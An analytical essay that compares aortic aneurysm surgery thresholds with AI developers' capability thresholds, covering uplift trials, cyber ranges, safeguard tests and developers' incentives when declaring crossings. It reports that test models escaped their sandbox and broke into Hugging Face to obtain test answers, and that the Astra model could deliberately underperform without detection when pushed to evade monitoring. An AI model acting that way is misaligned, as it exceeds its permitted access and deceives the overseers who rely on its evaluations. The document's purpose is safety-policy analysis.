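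In *Association of Mortality and Acute Aortic Events With Ascending Aortic Aneurysm* (2018), Guo, Appoo and colleagues found 20 studies with 8,800 patients and no randomised trials. Nineteen were each done at a single hospital, and 17 used old records. They concluded that the guidelines rested largely on expert consensus and a small number of observational studies.

Surgeons at Yale did some of the most influential work of that kind in the 1990s. They looked up how wide ascending aneurysms had been when they ruptured or dissected, and found a median of about 6 cm. Waiting until 6 cm would have been too late for half of those patients, so the surgeons recommended operating at 5.5 cm. This is a sensible way to choose a safety margin, but a break-even calculation also requires knowing how many 6 cm aneurysms stay intact, which a median among torn aneurysms doesn't show.

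Better figures are hard to get because surgeons operate on the patients researchers would like to observe. In all but two of the 20 studies, patients had surgery once they met the guideline criteria. *Aortic root dilation in bicuspid aortic valve disease*, a later study, covers people born with two flaps in the aortic valve instead of three. Surgeons operated on 65% of those whose aortic root, the part next to the heart, measured 4.5 to 5.0 cm, so the researchers had to model how many dissections would have occurred without surgery.

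AI developers will have the same difficulty. If a company adds safeguards early and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous.

Comparing treated and untreated patients whose aneurysms are the same size helps only a little. Monaghan, Orelaru and colleagues (2021), in *Should We Operate on Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm of 5–5.5cm*, identified 148 patients with two-flap valves, of whom 89 had surgery at once and 59 waited. The average diameters were about 5.3 and 5.2 cm. But surgeons and patients had chosen who would wait, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. In the 1960s, the same problem made surgery for small abdominal aneurysms look better than it was.

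Without a trial, the threshold for ascending aneurysms has been less stable than the abdominal one. For people with two-flap valves, American guidelines recommended surgery above 5.0 cm in 2006 and above 5.5 cm in 2014. In 2022 they kept 5.5 cm as the general rule for ascending aneurysms but accepted surgery from 5.0 cm by experienced teams. Surgeons have set up a randomised trial, TITAN: SvS, to compare early surgery with surveillance at 5.0 to 5.4 cm. It will be slow, because ascending aneurysms grow by only about 0.06 cm a year on Guo's pooled figures.

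Heart surgeons used a reasonable threshold for decades before anyone tested it, which is encouraging in one way for AI developers. But the surgeons could draw on a settled body of experience. Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which they attribute to the pace of change.

### Three things to validate

A capability threshold is useful only if the tests measure the ability correctly, the ability raises the risk of harm, and the safeguards lower that risk. A surgical trial checks the whole policy at once because it counts deaths at the end, while each method available for AI checks only part of it.

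| Method | The measurement | The link from capability to harm | The effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | Yes | As far as the task in the trial | Only if some participants use a protected model |
| Simulated cyber range | Yes | As far as a simulated break-in | Yes, for defences inside the simulation |
| Expert risk model | No | Estimates it | Estimates it |
| Incident data | Can expose an ability that tests missed | Yes, where incidents are common | Weakly |
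| Comparison between developers | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| Randomised safeguard test | No | No | Yes |

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best uplift trial so far ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

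This design shares most features of the aneurysm trials. It randomises people, who are plentiful, instead of models, and one novice's failure doesn't affect another's result. It also replaces the catastrophe with a harmless laboratory task that people can complete or fail.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference just missed statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps in the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

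The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few participants succeeded. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, nearly three times the share who did. The planners of the UK Small Aneurysm Trial were wrong about surgical deaths by a similar factor.

Even so, it was a valuable check on the measurements developers had been using. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and many people took such scores as a sign of what novices could now do. Tests on computers also suggest that AI helps novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet,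 and beat experts on three of four tests. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying scores at roughly 17% and 5%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

People disagree about why the laboratory results were so much weaker. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by hand and can't easily get from text. If that is the main barrier, better models may not help novices much. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view.

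But some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift.

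The result therefore went out of date quickly. METR (2026) notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers use on each new model. It says this schedule suits only releases that a company can largely reverse, such as a model it hosts itself.

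METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took months of work. The trial tested only novices, whereas thresholds for help to experts would need trials with teams of specialists. Specialists are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to create something new.

### Trials that companies have used to make decisions

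Anthropic's best-known uplift trial was much smaller and had a larger effect on policy. In 2025 the company tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares such studies and gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

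A trial of that size would not persuade surgeons to change when they operate, but Anthropic needed less from it. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. A small, ambiguous trial is enough to prevent a company from ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold. Treating the model as though it has crossed is reasonable when the safeguards are tolerable and reversible.

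Amazon reversed the burden of proof. Gupta and colleagues, who worked with the company's AI team, had 527 people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

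The researchers set the criteria in advance. The model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure of a plan's quality, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and updated its filters. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

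No other study here goes through the full cycle of setting a threshold, finding that a model crosses it, adding safeguards and measuring again. Fixing the criteria beforehand also stopped the company from choosing a convenient standard afterwards. But requiring two significant results makes it easy to miss a real effect. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it and the two are independent, both will do so only 64% of the time. The study also corrected for multiple comparisons, which lowers the chance further. The model's help with the operational side of revised chemical plans came close to the limit but didn't count as a crossing, though it might well have under Anthropic's rule.

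Statistical significance is a poor standard for safety when the developer chooses the size of the trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's Beam model than with Kimi K3, a rival's existing model. Comparing the two models is a good way to measure marginal risk, which comparisons with the internet can't do. However, Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. If "no significant difference" were enough to justify a release, a company could improve its chances of meeting the standard by recruiting fewer people. A better standard would require a trial large enough to rule out a stated amount of uplift, such as a doubling.

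### Simulated cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. It comes closer to the conditions of a medical trial than anything in biology does. Evaluators can reset the network and run the same unchanged model again, the attempts are independent, and a successful attack harms no one.

Ranges have so far produced impressive demonstrations from few attempts. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but not to rank two models with much confidence. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes about 190 runs, which requires a lot of computing power but is far easier than recruiting 190 novices.

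Evaluators could also use ranges to test defences, by randomly choosing which runs have an alarm system or a human team trying to stop the intruder, and comparing how often the model succeeds. If a model completed the attack in 60% of undefended runs and 5% of defended ones, it would be capable of the attack, but much less dangerous to well-defended companies than evaluators would infer from the undefended runs alone.

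Simulated networks still differ from real ones, which contain old equipment, odd configurations and staff who may notice something strange. Evaluators can't copy all of that, so a simulation may be harder or easier to break into than the average target. To find out, researchers would need incident data to check whether models that do better on simulated networks also contribute to more real break-ins.

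### Expert estimates of the path to harm

Nobody can run an experiment on the last steps from an ability to a catastrophe, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected such estimates alongside the 2025 laboratory trial. Its forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The predicted risk rises much less than the uplift, presumably because an attacker would still need the intention, the materials and a way to spread the disease.

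A biological threshold needs an estimate like this, which connects a test result to a change in risk, but it is hard to know how far to trust the estimate. On the question that could be checked, the experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) overestimated both the novices and the AI. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. After learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts, they agreed much more closely about biological risk, though they could still be wrong.

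*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. In phishing, for example, criminals trick people into giving up passwords. If 20% of messages get past the filters, 10% of those fool the recipient, and 30% of the stolen passwords open something valuable, about one message in 170 succeeds. If AI doubles the share of recipients who are fooled, the success rate doubles too, but better filters that halve the number of messages getting through would cancel the increase.

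Jackson and colleagues argue that many developers' cyber thresholds depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence. A network at least makes each assumption visible, and researchers can replace guesses with data as they get it.

It also shows how much a trial should change people's minds. Suppose an expert thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core laboratory tasks, and a 70% chance that it made no difference. The 2025 trial had a 64% chance of missing a doubling, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if there was nothing to find. So the expert's 30% should fall to:

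(0.30 × 0.64) ÷ (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 22%

If the trial had reached the 90% power its planners wanted, the same result would have cut the figure to 4%. This calculation uses only the result's lack of statistical significance. The AI group did slightly worse, which should lower the estimate a little more. People who cite the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices are treating it as if it had the planned power.

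### Incidents and comparisons between developers

Incidents are the only direct evidence about real harm, and they are accumulating in cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues recount two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. These cases are strong evidence of a link between capability and harm.

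Reports of attacks involving AI don't show how strong the link between AI and attacks is, because nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed, or how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. Doctors had this problem with aneurysm rupture rates until they studied whole populations as well as referral hospitals. For AI, the equivalent would be a systematic sample of attacks, with investigators recording whether the attacker had used AI and for what.

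The absence of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. At 95% confidence, three years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 63%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the evidence that it is lower has to come from elsewhere.

Developers also differ in how strictly they protect their models, so researchers could compare how often criminals misuse each one. But the models differ in ability too, and criminals blocked from one model can switch to another. Suppose two companies each have 100 successful misuses a year. One adds a filter that stops all 100, but 60 of the blocked criminals succeed with the rival's model instead. Comparing the two companies would then show zero misuses against 160, which makes the filter look perfect, although total misuse has fallen by only a fifth, from 200 to 160. Researchers therefore need to count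 misuse across the whole industry before and after a change, which would require companies to share records.

### Randomised tests of safeguards

Safeguards are much easier to test than catastrophes. The two measures that matter for a filter are the share of misuse it blocks and the share of legitimate work it wrongly refuses, and both kinds of event happen often enough to count.

A developer could compare wrongful refusals by randomly assigning accounts to one of two filters that it already considers safe. If the old filter wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate biology requests and the new one 1%, about 4,600 requests would be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if many came from the same users. A large company could collect them quickly. Experts would have to judge a sample of refusals without knowing which filter had made them.

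Studying misuse requires paid testers, because it would be wrong to leave real criminals unfiltered as a control group. If 40% of testers get dangerous help past one filter and 20% past another, a trial with about 160 testers would probably detect the difference. Benchmarks are a cheaper alternative. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, tests whether models refuse requests that carry biological risk. But people who want an answer will rephrase a question that a model refuses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

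A laboratory trial could test the safeguards and the model together. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off to measure what the models could do. A future trial could add a group using the same models with the filters on, which would show how much of any uplift the filters removed. METR says most of the costs of such a trial are fixed and adding another model is straightforward, though a third group would still need enough participants to give a clear answer.

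Even a large test of this kind can make a filter look safer than it is, because attackers learn from one another. If a filter stops 99 testers out of 100, the hundredth can still publish the method for everyone else to copy. Researchers should also record how long the first success takes, whether the same method works for other people, and how quickly the developer can block that method.

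## Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold has no effect until somebody decides that a particular patient or model has crossed it. A surgeon decides whether an aneurysm has crossed it, and in some countries the surgeon or the hospital earns more by operating more, which creates a financial incentive to operate too early. An AI developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and it has a financial incentive to declare this too late because the declaration brings extra costs and delays.

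### Repairs below the guideline size

Surgeons often operate before an aneurysm reaches the threshold, and how often they do so varies widely by country. *Variations in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Care* (Beck, Sedrakyan and colleagues, 2016) compared registries from 11 countries for 2010 to 2013. Guidelines recommended waiting until 5.5 cm in men, but 31% of the unruptured aneurysms repaired in men were smaller. The share ranged from 6% in Iceland to 43% in Germany. About three-quarters of these smaller aneurysms were within half a centimetre of the threshold, so most early repairs departed only slightly from the guidelines.

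Hospitals in one country can differ just as much. *Variation in Surgical Treatment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms With Small Aortic Diameters* (Karthaus, Vahl and colleagues, 2020) examined 9,039 planned repairs in the Netherlands. Overall, 15% were below the guideline size (5.5 cm for men and 5.0 cm for women), but the share was 2% at one hospital and 40% at another. The average hospital did about 150 of these repairs. If every hospital had the same underlying rate, a hospital of that size would nearly always record between 9% and 21%, so chance can't explain the range.

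American surgeons operate early more often. *Characterizing the frequency and indications for repair of abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Fan, Buckner and colleagues) found that 38% of 44,820 planned repairs between 2010 and 2020 were below the recommended size. According to Physician's Weekly, the share of repairs below 5.5 cm in New England rose between 2003 and 2015, although the results of the two large trials of open surgery were already out.

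Some early repairs follow from secondary triggers or other problems with the artery. Fan and colleagues reviewed the reasons for 147 early repairs at their own centre. In 23% the patient also had an iliac aneurysm, in 10% the aneurysm bulged to one side, in 10% it was growing fast, and in 7% the patient was anxious. In 41% nobody had recorded a reason. If the same held nationally, American surgeons did about 7,000 early repairs without a documented reason, and 35 of those patients died in hospital. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one centre to the whole country, and some surgeons may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

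### Whether payment explains early repair

Wanhainen called the variation between countries disturbingly large and asked whether it was all about money. Beck and colleagues have the best evidence that money matters. In Australia, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, where health systems pay at least partly per operation, the odds that a repair was below the guideline size were 2.25 times those in the other seven countries (confidence interval 1.35 to 3.78). At that ratio, if 20% of repairs were below the guideline size in a country that didn't pay this way, 36% would be in one that did.

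But four countries are a small group, and they differ from the others in more than payment. American surgeons used endovascular repair for 79% of unruptured aneurysms and Hungarian surgeons for 28%. Across all 11 countries, 31% of endovascular repairs were below the guideline size, compared with 21% of open ones. Beck and colleagues had no data on how individual patients were insured. A national payment system also can't by itself explain why Dutch hospitals ranged from 2% to 40%.

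Dutch hospitals have another incentive to operate early, because each must perform at least 20 planned repairs a year. None of the surgical units that Karthaus and colleagues surveyed said it operated early to reach that number. For *Factors Influencing Vascular Surgeons’ Compliance with Elective Repair Guidelines*, Brust, van Gestel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 Dutch surgeons. They all denied that the minimum affected their own decisions but thought it might affect other hospitals.

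The surgeons talked more about their patients. Some patients could not sleep for fear that the aneurysm would burst, and reassuring them could take three consultations. Sometimes the referring doctor had already promised an operation. One surgeon found it hard to explain to a patient with a 5.4 cm aneurysm why he should wait until it grew another millimetre. Some surgeons also applied the 5.5 cm threshold to CT scans, which give larger readings than the ultrasound method used in the trials. Payment probably explains part of the variation, and patients' fear and differences in measurement probably explain much of the rest.

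Surgeons also misjudge how often they operate early. Three-quarters of the 44 Dutch units that answered the survey underestimated how many of their repairs were below the guideline size. Thirty-four units put the share below 5%, but for 11 of those it was above 15%. The units had little to gain by lying, because the researchers knew which hospital had sent each answer and could check it against the national audit. In the interviews, all 12 surgeons first said that they never operated below the threshold, and some then described cases in which they might.

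Coordinators of the UK Small Aneurysm Trial measured each aneurysm and reported its width to the surgeon, so the person who would operate did not take the measurement. This was only a partial safeguard. Surgeons could still depart from the rules, and sometimes did, but the investigators could see when this happened.

### The cost to a developer of declaring a crossing

An AI developer has the opposite incentive. If it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay the release, pay for more safeguards and turn away some customers, while competitors carry on. A declaration also advertises how capable the model is, which gives the developer some reason to make one, but the drawbacks are usually larger and more immediate.

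Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Under the old policy, crossing the higher biological or AI research threshold was generally understood to mean that Anthropic must protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed would therefore have badly damaged the company, and he expected little public benefit from one company stopping alone.

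Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. He was defending a change he had pushed for, so he is not neutral, but companies rarely volunteer that their risk assessments were under this kind of pressure. The February 2026 judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 rested largely on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which left a lot of room for such pressure to affect it.

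Anthropic reduced the consequences of declaring that a threshold had been crossed by replacing its commitment to pause with regular risk reports. Karnofsky argues that staff will find it easier to describe a risk honestly if the description doesn't automatically stop the company's work. GovAI accepts that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a crossing, and prefers openness about what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. But it points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader objected that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial interests of the people making these decisions.

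Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold crossed, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But the evidence of faster progress had also become stronger by then, so the lighter burden of declaring may not have been the reason. The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it once would have. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic at this threshold only to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap. If nothing follows from a declaration, a company loses nothing by declaring honestly, but the threshold then protects nobody directly. It would be better to attach consequences that a company can bear and will carry out.

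### From the Hugging Face incident to the release of Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a company declaring, to its own disadvantage, that a model had crossed a threshold. The case began with a security failure involving other models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then reported that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

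OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold covers a model that can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The incident came close to that description, since the models attacked a real company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI still rated Sol as High. Possible reasons are that several models took part and that people can disagree about how well protected the target was. But the case shows that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes considerable judgement, even after the model has acted in the real world. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

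On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

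On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused training for two weeks, that monitoring required roughly 20% more computing power, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to stop the work.

The threshold may not deserve all the credit for the pause. OpenAI later said it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident, to make its research systems more secure. But it had also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The incident and the threshold crossing came so close together that outsiders can't separate their effects. The threshold's clearest contribution was the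 extra monitoring and security for Astra itself.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had outscored Sol by a wide margin on tests of hacking ability and had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI also judged its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

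Two days later OpenAI released the model, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. On 9 September the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

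By 1 September most of the expensive work was over, so confirming the crossing required little more from OpenAI. The 7 August announcement was harder to make, and it came at a bad time commercially. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the company faced a possible stock-market listing and growing competition. OpenAI made the announcement anyway, so commercial incentives clearly don't decide everything. But it had just had an embarrassing public failure, which gave it an unusually strong reason to look careful. A company with no recent incident might have waited for firmer evidence.

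### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

Anthropic had made a similar decision 15 months earlier, when it put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon was low, though it had not shown that the model could do so.

OpenAI turned its provisional finding into a definite one in 25 days. Anthropic was still uncertain more than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, and had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This is largely because evaluators can test whether a model can break into a computer system by watching it try, but they can't watch a novice release a pathogen.

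The decision still led Anthropic to develop filters that were much harder to trick, which Karnofsky believes it would not have done without the policy. The work involved many departments, including the engineers who ran the filters and the staff who handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic also published a report on its safeguards, and staff who wanted to loosen one then had to consider how they would explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. But the target was achievable, so nobody had to choose between declaring that a threshold had been crossed and shutting down the company's main work.

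### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Both companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. The gain from this rule can be large. Suppose a company tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. If it adds safeguards only when it has proof of danger, it might catch six of the ten and needlessly restrict two safe models. If it adds them unless it can rule out danger, it might catch all ten and needlessly restrict 27 safe models. The stricter rule catches four more dangerous models but needlessly restricts 25 more safe ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as restricting a safe one.

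The rule also gives the company a reason to run good tests. Because doubt leads to safeguards, better tests can save the company money by showing that a model doesn't need them. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a company that tested less thoroughly would be less likely to have to act.

When tests can no longer rule anything out, the company in the example would restrict all 100 models, including 90 safe ones. Restricting them all is better than waiting for proof only if missing a dangerous model is more than 22 times as bad as a needless restriction. That could easily be true for a low-burden filter against a catastrophic harm, but false for a halt in development. Outsiders would also learn nothing about a particular model from the announcement, because every new model would get the same one.

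Surgeons could not use this rule. They can never rule out a rupture, so they would have to operate on every aneurysm. The rule suits AI better because most AI safeguards, unlike surgery, can be reversed.

Every leading AI model may soon meet the rule. A low score is less reassuring if a model can hide its abilities, as Astra did when researchers pushed it to. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which companies cannot show whether risks are low or high, and fears that a company that stopped work in that zone would seem to be raising a false alarm. People also mistake a possible risk for a confirmed one. On 18 August, for example, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, when OpenAI had said only that it might.

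Developers could keep the rule useful by deciding beforehand what would count as ruling a capability out. If a model fails a task 29 times in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%, as long as the attempts are independent and the model is performing at its full ability. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. A developer that states the limit and the number of attempts in advance can't quietly relax the standard for a model it wants to release.

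Treating the finding as provisional, with a deadline for resolving it, would also help. Reversible measures such as monitoring and restricted access could start immediately, and a long halt could wait for stronger evidence. If the deadline passes without an answer, as it would have in Anthropic's biological case, the company could routinely require the safeguards for all models of that strength instead of presenting them as a response to one model.

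### Outside checks

A developer that can avoid expensive safeguards by ruling out a danger has a reason to accept weak tests that seem to rule it out. OpenAI itself describes outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation. Such checks matter even when people are honest, because most of the Dutch surgeons were wrong about their own practice, as a comparison with the records showed.

Outside assessors have begun to get the access they need, though on the companies' terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version of the model without the usual restrictions and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these conditions, so readers can allow for them, but they can't tell what the account would have contained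 without them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved. The two organisations were to publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including some that the public could not use. This access is valuable because a company may use a model internally for months before outsiders can test the released version. But the exercise was a pilot on the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and it did not give METR the power to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

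Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers how to select outside reviewers for a risk report and what access to give them. But as GovAI explains, it requires outside review only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", meaning that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description. A company reluctant to declare a crossing could therefore avoid a review that might contradict it, though it can also volunteer for one, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in the autumn.

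State laws may eventually make outside checks less dependent on the companies' goodwill. California already requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, but developers write them themselves. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law's value will depend on whether auditors can test the models or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

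Surgery offers some evidence that published comparisons can change behaviour. Vascular News' *Significant variations in the interpretation of the ESVS AAA guidelines* reports that a 2008 study put the British death rate after planned repair at 7.5%, higher than in any other country in Europe or Australasia. British surgeons started a programme to halve the rate, and by 2012 it had fallen to 2.4%, though the spread of endovascular repair probably accounts for part of the fall. The comparison was possible only because hospitals in different countries counted the same thing. In AI, an outside body could run the same tests on every company's models and publish the results. Each company would still decide what to do, but its own measurements would no longer be the only ones.

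## When and why thresholds are revised

Surgeons have kept the 5.5 cm threshold for men for more than 25 years, although the two risks it was based on have fallen since the 1990s. Far fewer patients now die from repair, and small aneurysms rupture less often. AI developers have revised their thresholds several times in three years and have rarely cited new risk estimates as the reason.

### A lower threshold for women

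European guidelines, last revised in 2024, and a joint American guideline from 2022 set the threshold at 5.5 cm for men and 5.0 cm for women. NICE's 2020 guideline for England uses 5.5 cm for everyone.

No trial has compared thresholds in women, so the case for 5.0 cm is indirect. *AAA Revisited* (Kessler, Klopf and colleagues, 2022) reports that women make up almost a third of patients who reach hospital with a rupture, although aneurysms are four to six times less common in women than in men. The healthy abdominal aorta is also smaller in women, averaging about 1.61 cm across compared with 1.86 cm in men, so an aneurysm reaches about three times the normal width at 4.8 cm in a woman and 5.5 cm in a man.

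Setting women's threshold at the same rupture risk as men's gives a similar figure. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* reports a higher risk of rupture in women with aneurysms of 5.0 to 5.5 cm (3.4%) than in men with aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm (2.2%). If risk doubles with every half-centimetre, as Thompson and colleagues found, a woman at 4.7 cm has about the same risk as a man at 5.5 cm.

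But repair is also more dangerous for women, who die from it at roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times the rate of men. In the break-even formula for surgery, if the death rates from immediate and later operations rise by the same factor, the break-even risk rises by that factor. A woman should therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of rupture before having surgery, which raises the threshold by about 0.4 cm, to 5.1 cm. That is between the 5.0 cm in the guidelines and the 5.2 cm that some surgeons have proposed.

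This agreement offers limited reassurance because the calculation starts from the men's threshold, which no trial has compared with a higher one. If men should wait until 6.0 cm, the same reasoning gives 5.6 cm for women. The international WARRIORS trial was set up to compare early endovascular repair with surveillance in women with small aneurysms. Like the trials in men, it can show whether early repair helps, but it won't identify the best diameter for repair.

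### Why safer surgery did not lower the threshold

If an operation becomes safer, surgeons should be willing to operate when the risk of rupture is lower. Endovascular repair kills far fewer patients than open repair did in the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, yet the CAESAR and PIVOTAL trials found no benefit from using it early on small aneurysms.

Part of the explanation is that safer surgery also helps the patients who wait, since most of them eventually have an operation. Suppose 1.5% of patients die from repair whether they have it now or later, and 60% of those who wait go on to have it. With the other values from the British trial, the break-even risk is (1.5 − 0.9) ÷ 2.6, or about 0.23% a year, compared with 0.6% in the original calculation.

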